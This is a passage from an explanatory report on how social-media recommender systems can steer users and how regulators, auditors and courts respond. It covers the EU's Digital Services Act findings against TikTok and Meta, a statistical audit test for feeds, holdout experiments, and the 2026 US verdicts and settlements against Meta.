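Randomisation makes it very likely that the campaign caused the increase, and two checks support this. Viewing of live streams, which were outside the ranking that the campaign changed, stayed the same. The campaign also had no detectable effect on people who never opened the app at night.

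The explanation is less certain. Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content. These users had few chances to show an interest in it, so the recommender kept showing them little. When the campaign placed a celebrity in the feed, users responded, and the recommender learned from their responses and kept showing them related videos after the bonus had ended. Luo and colleagues call this *forced exploration*.

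The later feeds fit this account in some respects. The categories that gained the most were those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds before the experiment, while books, cars and news declined. The gains lasted through the eight weeks after the campaign. People also played a larger share of what the app recommended in almost every category, as one would expect if the recommendations suited them better.

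But the shifts were small. Games gained the most, rising from 3.9 to about 4.1 per cent of recommendations, and celebrity entertainment itself went from 2.03 to 2.06 per cent. If people watch different things late at night, staying up longer would change the mix even if the recommender learned nothing new. A week of later nights might also have formed a habit, which could explain why the effect persisted. The platform could separate these explanations by repeating the campaign and keeping the responses of a random half of the users out of the data that personalises their feeds. If only the other half went on watching more, the recommender's learning would be the cause.

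The reminder was another attractive video, and nobody had to stop watching, so the experiment doesn't show that enforced breaks fail. It also didn't measure sleep, so the harm is a reasonable inference from later nights. The result does show that an operator should measure total use for weeks after a campaign, as well as whether people saw the message. If the explanation is right, an operator that delivers a safeguard through the feed also needs to keep responses to it out of the training data.

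Enforced breaks could produce similar data. A service that records who resumes watching after a break, and which videos they saw before it, could train its policy to choose videos that bring people back. The service would then comply with a rule requiring breaks while making them less effective.

### The Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta

The European Union has begun to demand changes of this kind under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks that arise from their design and algorithms, including risks to minors and to physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. A regulator can therefore act without proving that a policy learned a harmful strategy because it increased engagement, or that the strategy harmed a particular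 person.

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May. It has published three sets of preliminary findings on how their feeds are designed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) came out in February. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) followed in July, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* in November. The table summarises the Commission's case:

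| | TikTok, 6 February 2026 | Instagram and Facebook, 10 July 2026 | TikTok, 6 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, personalised recommender | the same four | "rabbit hole effect" of the recommender |
| Gaps in the risk assessment | minors' use at night, how often people open the app | minors' use at night, how optimising reels and stories could lead to excessive use | how the algorithm may lead people into repeated videos on subjects such as sadness or body image |
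| Safeguards judged ineffective | time-management tools, parental controls | the same, plus tips and links to mental health resources | diversified recommendations, "not interested" button |
| Changes sought | disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks (including at night), adapt the recommender | turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender less engagement-oriented | rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time, improve user controls, test the algorithm regularly |

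For the February and July findings, the Commission cites the companies' risk assessments, internal data and documents, their answers to its questions, published research, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. It objects that TikTok's time-management tools are easy to dismiss and add little friction, and says much the same of Meta's, including those on by default for teenagers. It also says that parental controls take time and skill that parents may not have.

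The criticism of dismissible tools fits the two-selves model. But the press releases give no figures for how often people dismiss the tools or how much stronger tools would reduce app use. The case that the proposed breaks would work is therefore weaker than the case that the existing tools don't work.

### TikTok's rabbit holes

The November finding deals most directly with the recommender policy. *TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (Report, 2026) summarises the mechanism described by the Commission. When someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system treats this as interest and recommends more of them. Repeated exposure may increase sadness or anxiety, lower self-esteem, or make an existing eating disorder worse. Even a myopic policy, which does no planning, would produce this loop if it were trained on viewing time.

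*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They focused on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as the "what I eat in a day" trend. An exclusion rule would miss these videos, because the harm alleged by the European Commission comes from seeing them repeatedly.

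TikTok already uses "dispersion" techniques to limit repetition by diversifying the feed after ranking, much like the caps described earlier. The Commission judged them ineffective. It also concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. In the Commission's view, the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's stated wish to see less of something. It therefore wants TikTok to change the signals used for ranking as well as the resulting list.

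This is a sensible response if watch time causes the repetition, because a cap alone would have to counteract the training reward indefinitely. It would also be a drastic change for a service trained mainly on watch time, such as Kuaishou's newest recommender. But the Commission keeps its specific test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is.

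TikTok may have better evidence of its own. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that about 10 per cent of users were in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, an American teenager who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. His feed had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone cannot show whether the changes would have protected him, but comparing the whole control group with other users could show how far the changes reduced repetition, and perhaps whether they reduced harm.

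### Replies, status and new laws

TikTok rejects both findings. In February it told Gizmodo that the Commission's depiction of its platform was "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge the findings by every available means. In November, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, a spokesperson called the new statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said TikTok gave users direct and intuitive control over what they see.

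Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the July finding as contestable and the decision as better understood in strategic and symbolic terms. The wording of Article 35 leaves room for such a dispute. It requires effective measures, but a company can argue that it may choose them itself, and that a less engagement-oriented recommender is only one option.

All three findings were still preliminary as of November 2026. The companies can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram was continuing in July.

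Two further laws could make some of these demands explicit. The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection law meant to cover addictive design and other practices. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. Neither law would bind companies until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

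Much would depend on the word "solely". In the earlier example, Dana's feed would no longer rely solely on engagement after adding a predicted survey answer with a weight of 0.5, but it would still show the parking argument above the recipe.

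## Audits, data access and liability

The European Commission can question TikTok and Meta about their feeds and read their internal documents. Most other outsiders who suspect that a recommendation policy is harmful have no such powers. They can study its recommendations, ask the company for data, or sue it and obtain its records through the courts.

### Why reading the model is not enough

X's published ranking code doesn't show which posts a particular user is likely to reply to, because those predictions come from millions of learned parameters combined with the user's history.

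Even a policy that anyone could read wouldn't show how users react to it. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarisation experiment was a table of estimated rewards, and the steering plan in the worked example is simply to show seven opposing posts and then aligned ones. Whether that plan makes a user more partisan depends on her reaction, which is in neither the table nor the plan. The model also contains no record of why the company kept it. If a version won an A/B test because its users came back more often, an investigator would find that reason in the test results.

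This limits what the GDPR's requirement for meaningful information about automated decisions can achieve. There is disagreement over what counts as interpretable, and Albanie and colleagues also worried that the regulation is so demanding that it may have little practical effect. Even if it forced companies to use simpler models, a very simple model can learn the one-line steering plan.

In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice clarified that a company must explain intelligibly which procedure and principles it applied to a person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. From such an explanation, Dana might learn that her feed shows her arguments about parking because she comments on them, but she wouldn't learn how a year of those arguments had affected her. The requirement mainly covers decisions with legal or "similarly significant"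 effects, and it is unclear whether ordering posts counts as one.

Financial regulators have faced a similar problem with high-frequency trading, in which algorithms trade faster than people can follow. Traders can manipulate a market by *spoofing*, which means placing large sell orders above the current asking price and quickly cancelling them. Albanie and colleagues describe two regulatory responses to such manipulation. Some regulators made traders tag each trade with the algorithm that made it. This helped regulators understand how traders interact, but as of 2017 nobody had shown that it prevented manipulation. Regulators also requested the algorithms themselves, which is of limited use when nobody can interpret them.

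Feeds may be harder to police than markets, because spoofing leaves a visible pattern of orders that are placed and then cancelled, whereas a post chosen to steer users looks like any other post. Tagging recommendations could still help an auditor by recording the policy versions and probabilities needed to compare policies.

### Test accounts and donated data

A *sock puppet* is an account that a researcher controls, usually through scripted software. For example, one new account could linger on dieting videos while an otherwise identical account skips them. If only the first account's feed fills up with dieting videos over several repetitions, the lingering is the cause. This method detects profiling and repetition without the company's cooperation.

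However, a script, like the bots in the YouTube study, has no preferences that a feed could change, so it could record the steering plan's burst of opposing posts but not their effect. The results also depend on how realistic the script is, and a company that recognises the bots can show them a different feed.

Undercover accounts work better for finding failures that are visible on screen. State investigators in New Mexico ran an undercover operation on Meta's platforms and said that no safety system caught the contact their account received. According to Fortune (2026), the operation became the basis of the state's lawsuit against Meta.

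*Donated data* comes from real users, who install a browser extension or download their records and share them. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues and the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues both used extensions to record what people saw. Donated data can show that vulnerable people see more of some kind of post, as Meta's internal research on teenagers did, but it can't show what they would have seen under another policy.

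Small groups are also hard to study through data donation. If 2 per cent of users have a gambling problem and are as willing to donate as anyone else, 1,000 donors will include about 20 of them. Even if researchers knew which 20, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more between that group and the other donors.

### A statistical test for two feeds

*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) proposes a test for auditors with *black-box* access, who can give the algorithm inputs and see the resulting feeds but can't look inside it. The inputs can describe invented users, so auditors need no personal data.

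Each rule the test enforces requires the algorithm to behave similarly for inputs x and x′, for every pair on a list. One of the paper's examples is a rule that medical advice about COVID-19 should not depend on whether a user leans left or right.

Cen and Shah count two feeds as "similar" if nobody could confidently tell, from a user's later decisions, which of the two inputs had produced her feed. The auditor doesn't observe any decisions, but considers a hypothetical "most gullible user", who takes her beliefs entirely from the feed. If even her beliefs would be statistically indistinguishable under the two feeds, other users' decisions should be indistinguishable too.

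The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the algorithm on x and on x′ to get two feeds of m posts each.
2. Fit a statistical model to each feed. This gives two estimates, a and b, each a list of r numbers that describe the mix of posts.
3. Fail the algorithm if (a − b)ᵀ I(a) (a − b) ≥ (2/m) χ²ᵣ(1 − ε).

I(a) is the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely the posts in a feed reveal the mix behind them. The right-hand side is a cut-off from a standard statistical distribution, and ε is the false-alarm rate the auditor accepts.

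Suppose a rule forbids signs of a gambling problem from affecting how many betting posts someone sees. The auditor invents two users who differ only in those signs, and describes each feed by one number, its share of betting posts. If the two shares are a and b, the left-hand side is (a − b)² / (a(1 − a)). With 100 posts per feed and ε = 0.05, the cut-off is about 0.077. If betting posts make up 5 per cent of the first feed and 20 per cent of the second, the result is 0.47 and the algorithm fails. If the shares are 5 and 8 per cent, the result is 0.019 and it passes. With 1,000 posts per feed, the cut-off falls to 0.0077 and the algorithm fails in the second case too.

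Cen and Shah prove that, for long feeds, an algorithm treating both users alike fails the test at most a fraction ε of the time. When a single number describes the mix, as here, the test also detects violations as well as the best unbiased test could. They assume that each post is drawn independently from the same mix, which would not hold for a real feed with a diversity rule.

An auditor who tests many pairs will get false alarms, about five in 100 at this setting. Cen and Shah suggest tolerating a certain share of failures. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) compares the platform's feed with the one a baseline algorithm produces from the same inputs. It runs the comparison in both directions because the result can depend on which feed supplies the Fisher information.

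A platform can comply without losing any reward, provided that it has varied enough content to choose from. Differences between the content of two feeds are harder to detect when each feed is varied, so a platform can pass by adding variety while keeping the content that earns it reward. Cen and Shah welcome this because, under the COVID-19 rule, users on the left and the right would both see advice from left-leaning and right-leaning sources.

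The same property is a weakness when the rule is applied to betting posts. With 100 posts per feed, feeds with 5 and 18 per cent betting posts fail, but feeds with 45 and 58 per cent pass, although the gap is 13 percentage points in both cases. A platform could therefore comply by showing everyone far more betting posts, so the rule would also need a cap on their share.

The test can enforce a rule about steering only if someone can write the rule as a comparison between inputs. Requiring similar feeds for left-wing and right-wing users would flag the policy in the polarisation experiment, but it would also flag an ordinary feed that shows people what they like. A policy that exploits a weakness everyone shares would pass the test, because it treats everyone the same.

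### Slow effects on small groups

To measure a policy's effects on people, a company needs a *holdout group*, a random set of users whom it keeps on a different version for months or years. Facebook used one in its year-long notification test. A short A/B test can easily miss harm that builds up slowly in a few people.

Suppose that 2 per cent of users are susceptible to a new policy. Each week it lowers their score on a well-being survey by 0.01 standard deviations, so they lose 0.5 over 50 weeks, and it has no effect on anyone else. The table shows how many people must answer the survey in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the harm at the usual level of confidence:

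| Length of test | Average effect, all users | People needed per group | Effect on susceptible users | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.0004 | 98 million | 0.02 | 39,000 |
| 50 weeks | 0.01 | 157,000 | 0.5 | 63 |

A two-week test with a million people in each group would almost certainly find no harm, and the company could truthfully report that result. After 50 weeks, 126 people would be enough if the company knew whom to ask. It would have to identify them before the test, for example with a survey about gambling or body image, because the policy might affect who reports a problem later. Searching through 100 possible groups afterwards would produce about five false alarms at the same level of confidence.

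A holdout group detects only differences between two versions. If the old policy harms people as much as the new one, the comparison shows no difference, so detecting the harm would require giving some users a chronological or random feed. Holdout users also have friends outside the group, whose posts and moods may reflect the new policy. If the change is a safety measure, the holdout group goes without its protection, as TikTok's control group did.

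### Audits and data access in Europe

Only a company can run a holdout test on its own feed, so outsiders need a legal right to the results. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can examine relevant data and premises and question staff. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report but can remove confidential information.

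The auditor checks whether the platform meets its legal obligations, such as assessing risks and taking reasonable measures against them. These checks do not measure harm, so a platform that never measured how its feed affects people with a gambling problem could still receive a good report if the auditor accepted its risk assessment. The platform also chooses the auditor, although the law requires the auditor to be independent and forbids fees that depend on the result.

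Article 40 lets regulators demand data to check compliance and require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender. It also lets researchers apply for non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU, under a procedure in force since 29 October 2025. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure.

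The national regulator where the platform is established decides on the application. For many of the largest platforms, this is the Irish regulator. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

The rules list personalisation data and A/B test results as examples of what researchers can request. Those results could show whether a company keeps the versions that make people return more often, which is how an outer loop would favour steering. But Article 40 covers only data that a platform already has and doesn't require it to run new experiments. If the company didn't survey users before and after a change, researchers can't request that comparison. The procedure is also so new that a year-long study using it could hardly have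 finished by late 2026.

Researchers can apply directly to a platform for publicly accessible data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Public data can show which posts exist and how many likes they have, but usually not who saw them.

### Two verdicts against Meta

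Lawsuits are another source of internal evidence, because American courts can order companies to hand over documents. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the states suing Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and messages. The prospect of disclosure may also discourage research, since a company that measures harm creates evidence against itself. A legal duty to measure harm would prevent companies from avoiding this risk by not doing the research.

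In March 2026, two juries decided against Meta within a day of each other. The table draws on the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and a presentation by the New Mexico Department of Justice:

| | Los Angeles | Santa Fe, New Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | a 20-year-old woman, Kaley G.M. | the state |
| Defendants at trial | Meta and Google's YouTube | Meta |
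| Finding | both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her | 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law |
| Amount | $3 million in damages and $3 million in punitive damages | $375 million, at $5,000 per violation |

Kaley testified that Instagram and YouTube had fuelled depression, body-image problems and suicidal thoughts. According to Thubron's *Jury reaches verdict in social media addiction trial, finds Meta liable*, her case tried to establish that infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms can be a defective product when companies tune them to maximise children's engagement. The defence blamed family turmoil and other offline causes.

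New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about safety and exposing children to harm, including sexual exploitation, and asked for about $2 billion. Many of the same experts testified in this trial and the one in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends in $375 million* (2026). They tried to show that Meta knew young children used its products and designed them in ways that exposed those children to harm.

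The verdicts are weak evidence about what a recommender policy learned. A jury can find a company negligent without deciding whether its algorithm learned a harmful strategy because it increased reward. The Los Angeles case also covered autoplay and endless scroll, so its verdict isn't specific to the ranking. Neither verdict depended on an experiment that changed the reward and measured the effect on users.

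The trial judge in Los Angeles, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would too. Meta also said it would appeal in New Mexico.

Thousands of similar cases are pending. In October, Meta settled with both young plaintiffs just before the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). A settlement compensates the plaintiff without a jury ruling on the evidence.

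### Is a learned ranking a product design?

Platforms have two main defences against such suits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects them from liability for what their users post. The First Amendment protects their own speech, including editorial choices. Plaintiffs therefore argue that the product's design caused the harm, regardless of what users posted.

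Courts have accepted this argument in part. Kuhl ruled that Section 230 doesn't automatically block claims about design. Legal Newsline reports that the federal judge overseeing a large group of related cases dismissed some claims under Section 230 and the First Amendment but let others proceed.

The case for treating a ranking as design starts with the engineers' decision to reward watch time, which is like a car maker's decision about where to put the fuel tank. Training then produces the ranking without anyone reviewing each choice. The alleged harm may also come from repetition, even when no single post is unlawful or objectionable. If plaintiffs could sue only over individual posts, nobody would be responsible for the sequence.

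Opponents reply that a feed without posts would harm no one, so a claim about ranking is really a claim about speech. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, argues that calling the target "product design" lets authorities get around speech protections, and that the speaker, not the platform, is guilty of illegal speech. A company that fears liability might also stop recommending lawful, helpful posts, such as those about recovering from an eating disorder.

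US appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal court let a mother sue after TikTok recommended a video of a choking challenge to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The court reasoned that Section 230 didn't apply because the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another federal court rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the gunman who killed nine people at a church in Charleston. It held that Section 230 protects arranging users' posts because that is part of publishing them.

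The two defences are in tension. If a ranking is the company's own speech, it is harder to describe as other people's content. If it only reflects users' behaviour, as Judge Davila suggested in the Californian feed case, the First Amendment claim is weaker. The companies can answer that a newspaper selecting readers' letters is both making an editorial choice and publishing what others wrote. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some curation of feeds as protected expression but expressly did not decide whether the same applies to algorithms that respond only to what users do.

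The pipeline stage where a remedy acts therefore matters in court as well as in engineering. A rule against training on watch time is easier to defend as a rule about design than a ban on showing many dieting videos in a row, because only the ban depends on what the videos are about.

### Orders, settlements and a new auditor

Winning a case against a platform doesn't by itself change how the platform ranks content. In the second phase of the New Mexico case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", even in ways that harm teenagers. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) reports that he compared Meta to a factory and the harm to pollution. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that under this theory Meta could be liable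 even if it isn't the only contributor to the state's youth mental health crisis.

The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to remedy the harm. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* lists further measures lasting five years, such as monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications. But he ordered no change to the algorithm. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he also declined to restrict infinite scroll or autoplay, and repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta said it would appeal.

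The order also raised a practical objection, calling the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" (quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site). A future plaintiff could answer this objection by proposing a numerical standard, such as a limit on how much two test users' feeds may differ, but the constitutional objection would remain.

Later that month, Meta settled with nearly all US states during a federal trial in Oakland, without admitting wrongdoing. Reports put the total at $17.1 billion to $18 billion, of which about $5 billion depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. A federal judge approved the deal the same day (MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026)).

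Under the settlement, Meta and a committee of state attorneys general jointly choose an independent auditor. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes how the auditor can see raw data and internal documents, question staff, and report concerns directly to the committee. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Swift (2026), a reporter at MLex, notes that New Mexico's court order didn't include such an auditor.

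JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) says that summaries of the auditor's findings will be public. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so outsiders are unlikely to see the data.

The auditor checks compliance with Meta's settlement, which leaves personalised ranking largely unchanged. Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* lists changes for teenagers, including a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and a prompt to pause after 15 minutes of continuous use. Autoplay stays on unless a teenager or parent turns it off.

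Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who testified at the trial, objects that the agreement lets Meta define harm. He told Boston 25 News (*Time limits and a midnight cutoff*) that the section on age checks was better because it includes measurement, independent testing and goals. A comparable goal for recommendations could limit how many more posts about bodies and eating Instagram shows to teenagers who already feel bad about their bodies than to other teenagers, a difference Meta's own researchers have measured.
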